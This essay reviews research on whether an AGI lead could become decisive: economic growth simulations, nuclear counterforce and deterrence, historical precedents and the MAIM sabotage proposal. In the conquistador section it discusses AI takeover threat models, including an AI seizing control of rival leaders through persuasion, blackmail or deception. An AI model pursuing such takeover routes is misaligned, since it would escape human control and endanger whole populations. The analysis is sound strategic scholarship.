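The s terms are the leader's head start, which lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. The a terms describe how each gap affects its own growth. If the follower can copy the leader's technology, a₁ is negative and the technology gap tends to close. If better AI helps the leader build even better AI, a₁ is positive and the gap widens by itself, as it would in an intelligence explosion.

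The remaining terms connect the gaps. The leader learns from using AI widely (β), better technology encourages wider use (ρ), and a higher income pays for more hardware (μ). When the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware can run, τ slows deployment, and min(D, H) limits its learning to the AI it can run. With plenty of hardware and fast investment, the income gap Y is T + D. When investment is slow, the gap takes longer to open.

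After the head start has faded, the feedback decides what happens. If hardware is plentiful, the gaps close when

a₁ + a₂ < 0 and a₁a₂ > βρ.

For the follower to catch up, the gaps must therefore tend to shrink by themselves, strongly enough to outweigh the way technology and deployment reinforce each other. In Sytsma's "scaling wall" example, a₁ and a₂ are both −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. Then a₁a₂ is 0.0625 and βρ is only 0.005, so the follower catches up. In the "development flywheel" example, a₁ and a₂ are both −0.2, but β and ρ are both 0.9. Then a₁a₂ is 0.04 and βρ is 0.81, so the lead grows even though the follower is good at copying.

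A shortage of hardware changes the conditions to

a₁ + a₃ + μ < 0 and a₁(a₃ + μ) > βμ.

A leader with a higher income can widen its lead even during a shortage, because it can buy hardware faster, run more AI, learn more from it and earn still more. In Sytsma's "stable gap" example, a₁ and a₃ are −0.15, μ is 0.05 and β is 0.2. The left side of the second condition is then 0.015 and the right side is 0.01, so the gap closes slowly. If β were 0.4, the right side would be 0.02 and the leader would pull away.

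### What 4,000 simulations found

Because nobody knows the real values of these parameters, Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges and recorded the outcome of each after 20 simulated years. The table gives his results for the shortest and longest head starts.

| Head start | Investment | Gaps close | Gaps grow, but income gap stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
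|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

A longer head start mostly made the leader's eventual advantage larger. It did not make the gaps more likely to grow, since they closed in 20 to 24 per cent of runs in every setting.

A hundredfold gap in income is extreme. A leader that started level with the follower would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to open one in 20 years. If it then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, it would be spending ten times the follower's income each year. In the runs where the gap grew but stayed below this level, the leader's income after 20 years was on average only 1.3 times the follower's. Sytsma's definition of a decisive economic advantage includes these runs too, although a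 leader could hardly ignore a rival with three quarters of its income.

Self-reinforcing technology was present in 1,942 (96 per cent) of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Reinvestment in hardware produced 80 of the remaining 82, and the development flywheel alone produced two. In a shorter article, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma reports that the median time to reach the hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took about three years.

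Sytsma also tested what would happen if the follower responded once the leader was five times as rich. One response, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains to slow its AI progress and hardware production. The other, "ecosystem containment", limits the use of the leader's AI in other countries. The table shows how often each prevented a hundredfold gap that would otherwise have occurred.

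| Response | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial worked more often when the follower acted earlier. With self-reinforcing technology, strong denial succeeded about a quarter of the time if the follower began while the gap was still small. Sytsma concludes that the timing of a response may matter more than its strength. But a follower can only deny chips to the leader if it controls something the leader needs, and the simulations assume that it does.

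### Why these shares are not probabilities

Sytsma warns against reading the results as a forecast that the first country with AGI has roughly an even chance of becoming a hundred times richer than its rival. The way he chose the parameters shows why. He drew a₁, the effect of the technology gap on itself, evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Positive values make up 62.5 per cent of that range, so the choice of range made technology self-reinforcing in most runs.

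Given the ranges of the other parameters, the gaps always grow when a₁ is positive, so at most about 37.5 per cent of runs could have converged. About 21 per cent did, which means the follower caught up in more than half of the runs where it could have.

How often a hundredfold gap appears depends on the same choice. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive a₁, and some 78 per cent of these reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only about 5 per cent of the others. The simulations can't establish how likely self-reinforcing technology is. Someone who gave it a 10 per cent chance, and accepted all of Sytsma's other ranges, would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13 per cent, while someone who gave it a 90 per cent chance would get about 70 per cent.

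The upper limit of 0.50 is partly a guess. Sytsma took Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automated research could speed up software progress, then assumed that half of software progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. The second assumption is about how much technology leaks, which is one of the main points of disagreement.

Sytsma also assumes that the feedback continues at full strength for 20 years. Because he measures gaps as logarithms, each doubling of a gap squares the leader's advantage, from 2-fold to 4-fold, then 16-fold, then 256-fold. With a₁ at 0.50, self-reinforcement alone would double the technology gap about every 17 months. Real software has limits, and a follower has more to copy as it falls further behind. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the lead would settle at a large but finite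 size, and fewer leads would grow at all.

The results for denial depend on similar choices. Strong denial lowers a₁ by 0.06, so technology with an a₁ of 0.30 remains strongly self-reinforcing at 0.24. Denial's low success rate against an intelligence explosion therefore partly reflects how weak Sytsma made it. The 92.8 per cent success rate without self-reinforcing technology comes from only about 80 runs.

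### What the model leaves out

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, so a shortage of human workers never holds back the economy. In an appendix he relaxes this assumption and finds that the leader can still pull away, but that wider use of AI adds less to income while people remain important to production. He also assumes that the AI works reliably and does what its owners want. An accident or loss of control could end the leader's advantage or make it worthless to the AI's owners.

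The model has only two sides, and they do not fight. A follower cannot attack the leader's data centres or form an alliance, although Davidson's argument about trade suggests that a bloc of followers might be larger than the leader. Sytsma says that his results concern income, and that whether a richer country could dominate a poorer one depends on other things, including deterrence.

The model also assumes that the same side stays ahead. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) gives a reason to question this. In its simulation of the American and Chinese economies, the United States keeps a stable lead in output while AI mainly helps people work. Once AI agents produce things independently, growth depends more on the number and capability of a country's agents, and China can begin to catch up. Sytsma's shorter article likewise suggests that China's ability to deploy technology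 and build infrastructure on a large scale could give it an advantage without the best models. But agents run on chips, and China would have to overcome its chip shortage before it could have more agents than the United States.

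## Could AGI overcome rivals that have nuclear weapons?

A country that had outgrown all its rivals might still be unable to make them do what it wants. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times the economic output of North Korea, yet they have little success forcing it to do things it strongly opposes. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani gave this example on the 80,000 Hours podcast while explaining their 2025 Foreign Affairs article, *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* North Korea's nuclear weapons have made an invasion far more dangerous, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because it also resisted pressure before its first nuclear test in 2006.

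A country has second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. A follower with this capability could be decades behind in AI and still destroy the leader's cities. According to Winter-Levy, the side that cares more about the outcome and will run a higher risk of war usually wins a dispute between nuclear powers, even if the other side is much richer and better armed.

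Nuclear deterrence protects some interests better than others. A government could credibly threaten nuclear war to stop an invasion, but few would believe the same threat over lost export markets or a rival's mines on the Moon. A follower might therefore keep its independence while losing most of its influence over the world economy, or over space. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Their allies may have some protection, but a rival company has none of its own.

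### How few warheads are enough?

Suppose that a follower has 300 warheads, and that an attack has the same independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | Almost zero |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

Even an attack that destroyed 99 per cent of the arsenal would leave three warheads, which could kill millions of people. If missile defence had a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one, the attacker would be in the position shown in the third row, with about one chance in four that at least one warhead got through.

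In practice, warheads tend to survive or be destroyed in groups. A single submarine can carry as many as 200, so an attacker that misses one submarine may face most of a country's arsenal. With four submarines at sea and a 95 per cent chance of sinking each, there is a 19 per cent chance that at least one escapes. A single error can also affect the whole attack. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the follower has a countermeasure that would save some of its weapons and that the attacker doesn't know about, the attacker cannot be more than 95 per cent sure of destroying them all, however good its sensors are.

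*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike would pay. Let V be the value of a successful strike, D the damage if it fails, I the cost of preparing it and π the probability of success. The attacker breaks even when

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If preparation costs nothing, V must equal D when π is 0.5, about a ninth of D when π is 0.9, and about a hundredth of D when π is 0.99. If failure would kill 100 million of the attacker's people, even a 99 per cent chance of success means an expected loss of a million lives. The paper contrasts this with a race to AGI, where it assumes that the loser has no second strike because the winner dominates it in every domain. But people disagree about whether AGI could take away a rival's second strike.

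They also disagree about whether a strike has to be perfect. Most academic specialists think that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would be of little use to the United States, because the other 10 per cent would still devastate it. But American policy has long been based on damage limitation, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. From this point of view, AI could make American threats more credible long before it made a perfect strike possible, though the president would still have to be willing to lose some cities.

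### How an attack might work

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could almost completely remove the danger from rivals' nuclear weapons. He expects better sensors to find mobile missile launchers and the quietest submarines, and millions or billions of mouse-sized drones to slip into enemy territory and sabotage nuclear forces. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He also allows for new inventions, such as a way to deactivate nuclear weapons remotely.

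*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion while assuming less exotic technology. It assumes that AI will make military engineering much cheaper by the mid-2030s, but doesn't assume superintelligence or even progress in robotics. The attacker would have to find the follower's submarines and mobile launchers, destroy its missile silos, stop it from launching as soon as its sensors detected an attack, and intercept any missiles that survived, all at nearly the same time.

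**Submarines.** Seawater blocks radar, so navies search for submarines mainly with low-frequency sound, which the ocean distorts and other noises drown out. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. Pimpale proposes radar satellites to detect the wakes of moving submarines, and laser satellites to find even stationary ones down to 200 metres in clear weather. Neither would detect a submarine lying still under cloud, so the attacker would also need underwater drones to follow each submarine after finding it.

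Winter-Levy expects defenders to jam these sensors and to play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China also keep their submarines fairly close to home, where they can protect them. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States tracked Soviet submarines well, but never well enough for a disarming strike. Those submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic.

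**Mobile launchers.** Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks. AI is well suited to finding these in satellite images, because the United States probably collects far more images than its analysts can examine. AI would not need to find every truck's exact position, since an attacker could bombard the area around it with nuclear warheads. But defenders can respond cheaply, without AI as good as the attacker's, by hanging nets over roads, building decoys and driving the launchers faster.

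A missile defence against a large attack would have to track hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them in less than 30 minutes. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. AI could help tell warheads from decoys, though a rival could manipulate its own missile tests to mislead the AI. A rival could also avoid missile defences by using other weapons, such as Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo that Russia is developing.

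Aschenbrenner cites Iran's 2024 attack on Israel, when defenders intercepted about 99 per cent of some 300 conventionally armed drones and missiles. The same success rate against 300 nuclear warheads would let about three through.

**Command systems.** An attacker could instead try to stop the order to retaliate from reaching the weapons. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to do this, and the hardest to assess. AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows that AI can break into a hardened network without human help, but that network had no active defenders. Nuclear powers use backup systems that run different software, and some parts may not be digital. An attacker also cannot safely test its malware on the real network, because the follower might mistake the test for the start of a war.

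Even a successful attack on the command system might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if an attack killed the country's leaders.

The political scientist James Fearon thinks these difficulties are insurmountable, according to the editors' introduction to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that the task is complex, that it can't be tested realistically and that a defender can respond in many ways. He concludes that even a state with enormous economic and conventional military advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival that had prepared its forces well. The testing problem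 is the hardest to solve with more intelligence, because even a better AI's simulations would depend on information the rival has hidden.

Disarming one nuclear rival would still leave the others armed. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale says that a state would have a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) if it could disable all other states' nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage. An American strike that disarmed China would not meet this standard if Russia could still retaliate.

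### Could AI make a first strike affordable?

Pimpale thinks nuclear deterrence has lasted because overcoming it would cost too much. He uses a Cold War measure called the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of a weapon with the cost of neutralising it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender would go bankrupt first. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the side with the missiles would go bankrupt first instead.

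But this example depends on a hundredfold fall in the cost of interceptors, and Pimpale predicts only a tenfold fall. That would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and the attacker would still have to pay for defences against decoys.

Even a tenfold fall in costs may be hard to achieve. Pimpale looks at the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and development make up 28 to 48 per cent of spending, administration and sales 21 to 22 per cent, and production the remaining 31 to 51 per cent. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. For a tenfold fall, production would also have to become 68 to 80 per cent cheaper. Pimpale expects some of this to happen because suppliers' prices also cover a lot of engineering. For example, a device that satellites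 use to measure their orientation can cost over $100,000 but contain parts worth only a few thousand.

He also assumes that the follower's costs stay the same because the follower lacks the leader's AI. But open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, so the follower's engineers would get much of the same help. The cost-exchange ratio would move in the leader's favour only if its lead were large, or if AI helped more with finding and intercepting weapons than with hiding them.

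Pimpale makes another argument that does not depend on costs. Older missiles were inaccurate, so they carried powerful warheads, and a strike on a large country would have killed millions of civilians. More accurate missiles could destroy the same targets with much smaller warheads. He estimates that a first strike might then kill tens of thousands of people, a number that governments have accepted in other wars. If he is right, better technology would weaken one of the moral restraints on nuclear war as well as the practical ones. However, a leader would have to trust an untested estimate of the death toll that leaves out what happens if the follower retaliates.

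### A race between finding and hiding

Most sceptics assume the follower has time to respond. Winter-Levy and Lalwani say the outcome depends on whether AI gives the leader new military abilities faster than other states can adapt. They accept that a very fast intelligence explosion "could really change the calculus".

Nuclear forces change slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. Even modest changes to warheads typically take ten years. If AI compressed decades of military research into a few years, a country behind in AI could not replace its submarines in time. It could deploy nets, decoys and new patrol routes much faster, and it could put more of its weapons on alert. The paper argues that constant innovation could probably preserve the ability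 to retaliate, at the risk of a destabilising arms race. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), the United States, Russia and China are already seeking to upgrade and enlarge their arsenals, which would give any attacker more targets.

The attacker might be slow too. It would have to build and launch satellites, manufacture interceptors and train its forces, and rivals would see much of this happening. Winter-Levy is more worried about AI that finds launchers or submarines in data the attacker already collects. That would need no new factories, and a rival might not know its weapons were no longer hidden. The attacker's generals and politicians would still need time to trust the results, but that might take months instead of decades.

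A leader that made threats based on such an ability might also struggle to convince its rival that the ability was real. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so the two sides may disagree about who is stronger. A follower that did not believe its submarines were visible would have no reason to give in. The leader could prove that it could see them by revealing where they were, but the follower would then move them and look for the flaw that had given them away.

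A follower that felt unsafe might become more dangerous to the leader, and harder to ignore, as its nuclear deterrent weakened. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI that could reliably locate missile submarines might erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate. Rendall and colleagues add that even unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quicker to use their weapons in a crisis.

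### Wonder weapons and slow transformations

Some people expect AGI to produce a single invention that decides a conflict. Jim Mitre of RAND calls this a "wonder weapon" in his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), which draws on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd. He asks what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of humans. His example of a wonder weapon is a "splendid first cyber strike", an attack on computer networks so complete that the victim cannot strike back in the same way.

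Such a weapon could upset the military balance in a region or help the leader win a conventional war. But in Mitre's example, the weapon removes only the victim's ability to retaliate with a cyberattack. Unless the weapon also reached the nuclear command system, the victim could still launch its missiles, and a government that had just lost control of its networks might be more likely to do so.

Mitre treats wonder weapons as only one possibility. AGI might instead change many parts of warfare at once, such as the contest between hiding and finding or the choice between a few precise weapons and many cheap ones. He says that, historically, the ability to adopt a military technology has mattered more than inventing it first.

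In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) develop this idea into a theory of general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses across the economy and need many other inventions to reach their full value. They argue that such technologies increase military power through many small improvements and higher industrial productivity, and that armed forces need decades to make full use of them.

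Their main case is electricity. Between the 1870s and the First World War, armed forces adopted it for searchlights, telegraphs, the firing of ships' guns and eventually radio. Russia was early to some military uses of electricity. Its electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and it pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904. But it had no leading electrical companies and too few trained people. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Germans read Russian marching orders sent by radio and captured about 100,000 men.

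Ding and Dafoe compare this with submarines to check whether Russia was backward in everything. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, some of them as good as any foreign design, and it used them effectively in the Black Sea. A navy could run submarines with a small group of specialists, whereas electrifying a whole army required a large electrical industry. The test is sensible, but a comparison of two countries and two technologies cannot rule out every other explanation.

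Ding and Dafoe conclude that AI's largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s, if AI takes as long as electricity did. That would give followers a long time to respond, but they wouldn't necessarily catch up. Ding and Dafoe reject the view that general-purpose technologies spread quickly and level the military balance, because a country without the right industry and workforce cannot make full use of what it copies.

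Armies took decades to electrify partly because they had to train engineers. Unlike electricity, AGI could speed its own adoption by designing the new equipment, writing the manuals and teaching the staff. It would shorten the delay most for software and least for ships, factories and habits of command. The forecast of the 2050s therefore looks late for cyberattacks and intelligence analysis, but much more plausible for a complete change in how armed forces fight.

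### The American monopoly, 1945–1949

The closest historical case to sole ownership of AGI is the American monopoly on atomic bombs, which lasted from the first American test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. During those years the Soviet Union helped communist governments take power across eastern Europe. In June 1948 it blocked the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin.

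President Harry Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain in July 1948. They were the same type of aircraft that had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, but these ones could not carry atomic weapons. The United States and Britain supplied Berlin by air, with more than 270,000 flights, until the Soviet Union ended the blockade in May 1949. Soviet forces did not shoot down the transport planes, perhaps partly because they feared atomic bombs. But the American monopoly on atomic weapons did not prevent the blockade, which lasted more than ten months.

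One reason is that the United States had very few bombs. It had about 9 in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in 1948. Specialists needed days to assemble one, and only a few dozen aircraft could deliver them. In May 1949 an American military committee led by General Hubert Harmon estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. The committee did not expect the attacks to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from advancing into western Europe.

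The Soviet Union therefore had a deterrent without any nuclear weapons. Stalin also acted as if threats did not frighten him. He told a British journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to scare people with weak nerves and that there were not enough of them to decide a war.

American leaders also had other reasons for restraint. Winter-Levy says they did not think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack, and they did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor. A participant in KatjaGrace's reading group suggested that caution mattered too. The United States would probably have refused a gamble with a 50 per cent chance each of world domination and destruction, but an AI that cared only about the average outcome might accept it. The precedent may therefore be a less reliable guide if an AI makes the decisions than if a government does.

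The American atomic monopoly shows that a state can be the only owner of a revolutionary weapon and still be unable to dictate to its main rival, and that the number of weapons matters as well as who invented them. But it doesn't show that an owner of AGI would be equally limited. The United States could increase its stockpile only as fast as its plants made plutonium and uranium, while the owner of AGI could copy its software onto every chip it had. Atomic bombs were also useful for little except destroying cities, which made it hard to threaten their use over the Berlin blockade. AGI could give its owner many smaller threats that are easier to believe, such as shutting down one port or one bank. However, Russia and China can now destroy many American cities, while the Soviet Union in 1948 could not destroy any.

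### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

History also has examples of small forces that defeated much larger ones. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo describes three conquests that began within about 25 years of each other:

- **Hernán Cortés** landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later he captured Tenochtitlán, the Aztec capital, which had more than 200,000 inhabitants.
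- **Francisco Pizarro** reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He ambushed the emperor at a meeting, took him hostage and gave orders through him.
- **Afonso de Albuquerque** helped plan the Portuguese seizure of ports around the Indian Ocean in 1506 and had taken several by 1513, usually with about a thousand soldiers. Some of his opponents had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo disputes the claim that taking over the world requires first having more power than everyone else combined. He thinks conquerors such as Cortés had somewhat better technology and much more experience of this kind of campaign, which made them better at strategy and diplomacy. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his weapons and trained them. He concludes that an AI might need only a modest advantage over its opponents, not "god-like" technology.

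Matthew Barnett objected that disease was the main cause of the European conquests in the Americas. Smallpox and other illnesses from Europe killed a huge part of the population, including the Inca emperor and his heir, whose deaths led to the civil war under way when Pizarro arrived. He pointed out that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to these diseases, until the late nineteenth century.

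Kokotajlo replied that disease had played no part in Afonso's success. He also argued that even if it had reduced the Aztecs' and Incas' strength by 90 per cent, they would still have been far stronger on paper than the Spaniards. Barnett answered that a society that loses 90 per cent of its people also loses its ability to organise, so its strength falls by much more. Kokotajlo thought that closer to half the people had died at the time, and noted that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had taken their emperor hostage and found allies. He added a caveat to his essay that such conquests might need "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three long history books. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion had not changed.

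The order of events supports Kokotajlo on the first part of Cortés's campaign, but Tenochtitlan fell only after the epidemic. Afonso's campaigns are the best evidence that a small force can win without help from disease, though he took ports rather than whole empires. He also failed to take Aden in 1513, which left the Red Sea trade route open to his rivals.

Cortés's local allies are a bigger problem for the idea that a few hundred men defeated millions. In the final attack on Tenochtitlán, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. When a participant in KatjaGrace's reading group raised this point, Kokotajlo replied that an AGI would also have human allies. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AGI advising one of them and ending up in charge.

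This is a fair reply if the question is whether a small group can gain power over a large one. But Cortés still depended on his allies. The Tlaxcalans, who resented Aztec rule, sheltered his army after it fled the capital, and he could not ignore them until he had won with their help. The owner of AGI might also need supporters, who could refuse to help, especially if they knew that the Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies.

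The conquests also don't show how to overcome a second strike. The Aztecs could kill Spaniards in Mexico but could not destroy Seville. If each Aztec city had been able to destroy Seville, Cortés's king would have had a strong reason to stop him.

Pizarro's capture of the emperor is the more relevant precedent, because he took command of the Inca state without first destroying its army. An AI that gained control over a rival's leaders by persuasion, blackmail or deception would not need to find the rival's submarines, because the people commanding the weapons would never receive an order to fire. Narayanan and Kapoor would doubt that any AI could be so persuasive. The rival would also be better prepared than the Incas, who were meeting Europeans for the first time and faced a commander who could copy what Cortés had done in Mexico a decade earlier.

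## What can rivals do before the lead becomes decisive?

Unlike the Incas, the rivals of an AGI project can see the danger coming. They can watch data centres go up, read forecasts of superintelligence and spy on the companies trying to build it. They can also act while they are still strong enough to change the outcome. A follower that expected only a moderate loss could accept coming second, but the more completely AGI would defeat it, the more it stands to lose by waiting and the greater the risks it should accept to stop the leader.

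AI companies add to the pressure when they publicly describe what they hope to gain, because officials in Beijing and Moscow can read these statements. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes Amodei's prediction that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

### Why a promise may not be enough

A rival that expects to fall behind may start a preventive war, fighting now to avoid a worse position later. War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer. In a 1995 article, James Fearon gave the commitment problem as one reason states sometimes fight anyway. A state that is getting stronger can offer its rival generous terms, but it cannot bind itself to honour them once it has nothing to fear. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is particularly plausible with AGI if the leader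 cannot credibly promise in advance not to use it for domination.

Suppose that a follower's present independence and influence are worth 100 points to it, and that it would keep only 20 if the leader gained a decisive advantage. It could try to sabotage the leader's AI programme. Sabotage has a 50 per cent chance of working and costs the follower 15 points on average, including the risk of retaliation. If it fails, the follower faces the same prospects as before. Let p be the chance that the leader will gain a decisive advantage if nobody interferes. Then

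value of waiting = 100 − 80p

value of acting = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (100 − 80p) − 15 = 85 − 40p.

| Chance of a decisive advantage (p) | Value of waiting | Value of acting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92 | 81 |
| 50% | 60 | 65 |
| 90% | 28 | 49 |

Acting is better whenever p is above 37.5 per cent, but the follower must rely on its own estimate of p, which may be wrong. Karl Mueller of RAND argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a state may attack if it fears its rival is about to become capable of a disarming first strike, even if such a strike is technically impossible.

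Now suppose that p is 90 per cent and the leader promises to leave the follower with 80 points instead of 20. If the follower trusted the promise, it could expect 82 points from waiting and 49 from sabotage. The leader would also prefer this deal to being attacked. But once it had a decisive advantage, it could leave the follower with only 20 points and nobody could punish it. If failed sabotage would cancel the offer, the follower should wait only if it sees at least a 39 per cent chance that the leader will keep its word.

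How much a follower would lose by acting matters just as much. If it would lose an average of 40 points or more, waiting would be better even if it was certain of defeat. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks as harmless as AI research, especially while many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might take that risk again if its rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

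*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, RAND, 2025) examines three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The newsletter Import AI quotes the revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, as finding that the odds of a preventive attack are highest when leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also think the advantage of being first will last.

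The commitment problem helps explain why the owner of AGI might be the attacker. If followers are catching up, the owner's position is about to get worse, and the owner cannot trust them to behave well once they have AGI too. The owner also knows what its own system can do, whereas a follower that attacks before AGI exists has to guess.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang try to turn the temptation to attack into a stable form of deterrence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that rivals will sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI. If every state expects this, none has much reason to try. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual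 assured destruction.

MAIM only loosely resembles nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack. Under MAIM, the follower disables the leader's project before it is finished. The follower therefore needs no second-strike capability, and the threat can work even if the leader would not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

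The follower would begin with mild measures and go further only if they failed:

1. Spies and hackers find out how far the project has got.
2. Insiders or malware secretly spoil training runs or damage equipment.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centres or the power stations that supply them.
4. Missiles or drones destroy the data centres.
5. The follower threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

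Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, adds more extreme possibilities, including frequent assassinations of AI researchers and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere. The electromagnetic pulse from the explosions could wreck electronics across the United States and set AI back by years. Starting with small attacks lets a follower show it is serious while the leader can still back down.

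The threat of attack deters a leader only if followers can see roughly how advanced its project is and can damage it badly. The leader must also believe that they would do so and know roughly what would provoke them. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to help meet these conditions by discussing thresholds for an attack, allowing inspections and building data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people.

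### Would followers see the danger in time?

A nuclear attack is easy to recognise, but AI development has no equivalent of a missile launch, as Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A company could hide its work underground or spread it over many sites, and even a rival that found the data centres might not be able to tell how dangerous the AI was. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute adds in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do.

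Hendrycks and Khoja reply that advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. They also think security at most laboratories is poor enough for a capable state to learn what it needs.

They are more convincing about hardware than about software. Satellite images can show roughly how much computing power a site has, as they did at Horinger, but they show nothing about its algorithms. Even METR's staff, working inside Anthropic, were very uncertain about how much the company's progress had accelerated. A foreign intelligence agency would have to make a similar judgement from fragments of stolen information.

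Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to allow them. MIRI considers this circular, because a follower needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat. The follower could threaten other targets until the leader let inspectors in, but that would look like blackmail.

The proposed threshold for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which large numbers of AI systems do AI research without human help. Wildeford and Delaney object that a leader could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. OpenAI's agents, for example, could take over a slightly larger share of its research each month, and no single increase would look like an act of aggression.

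Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threshold doesn't have to be exact. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining "sufficiently", and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is a fair reply, but everyone would notice a blackout, whereas a leader could cross the threshold for automated research without being sure that it had done so.

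They also disagree about how much time a follower would have. MIRI warns that a recursion might be over before anyone could respond, possibly within days or weeks, but Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years. MIRI would rather set the threshold much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Followers could monitor these more easily, but the leader would be harder to persuade because it would also have to give up many harmless and profitable uses of AI.

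### Would sabotage work?

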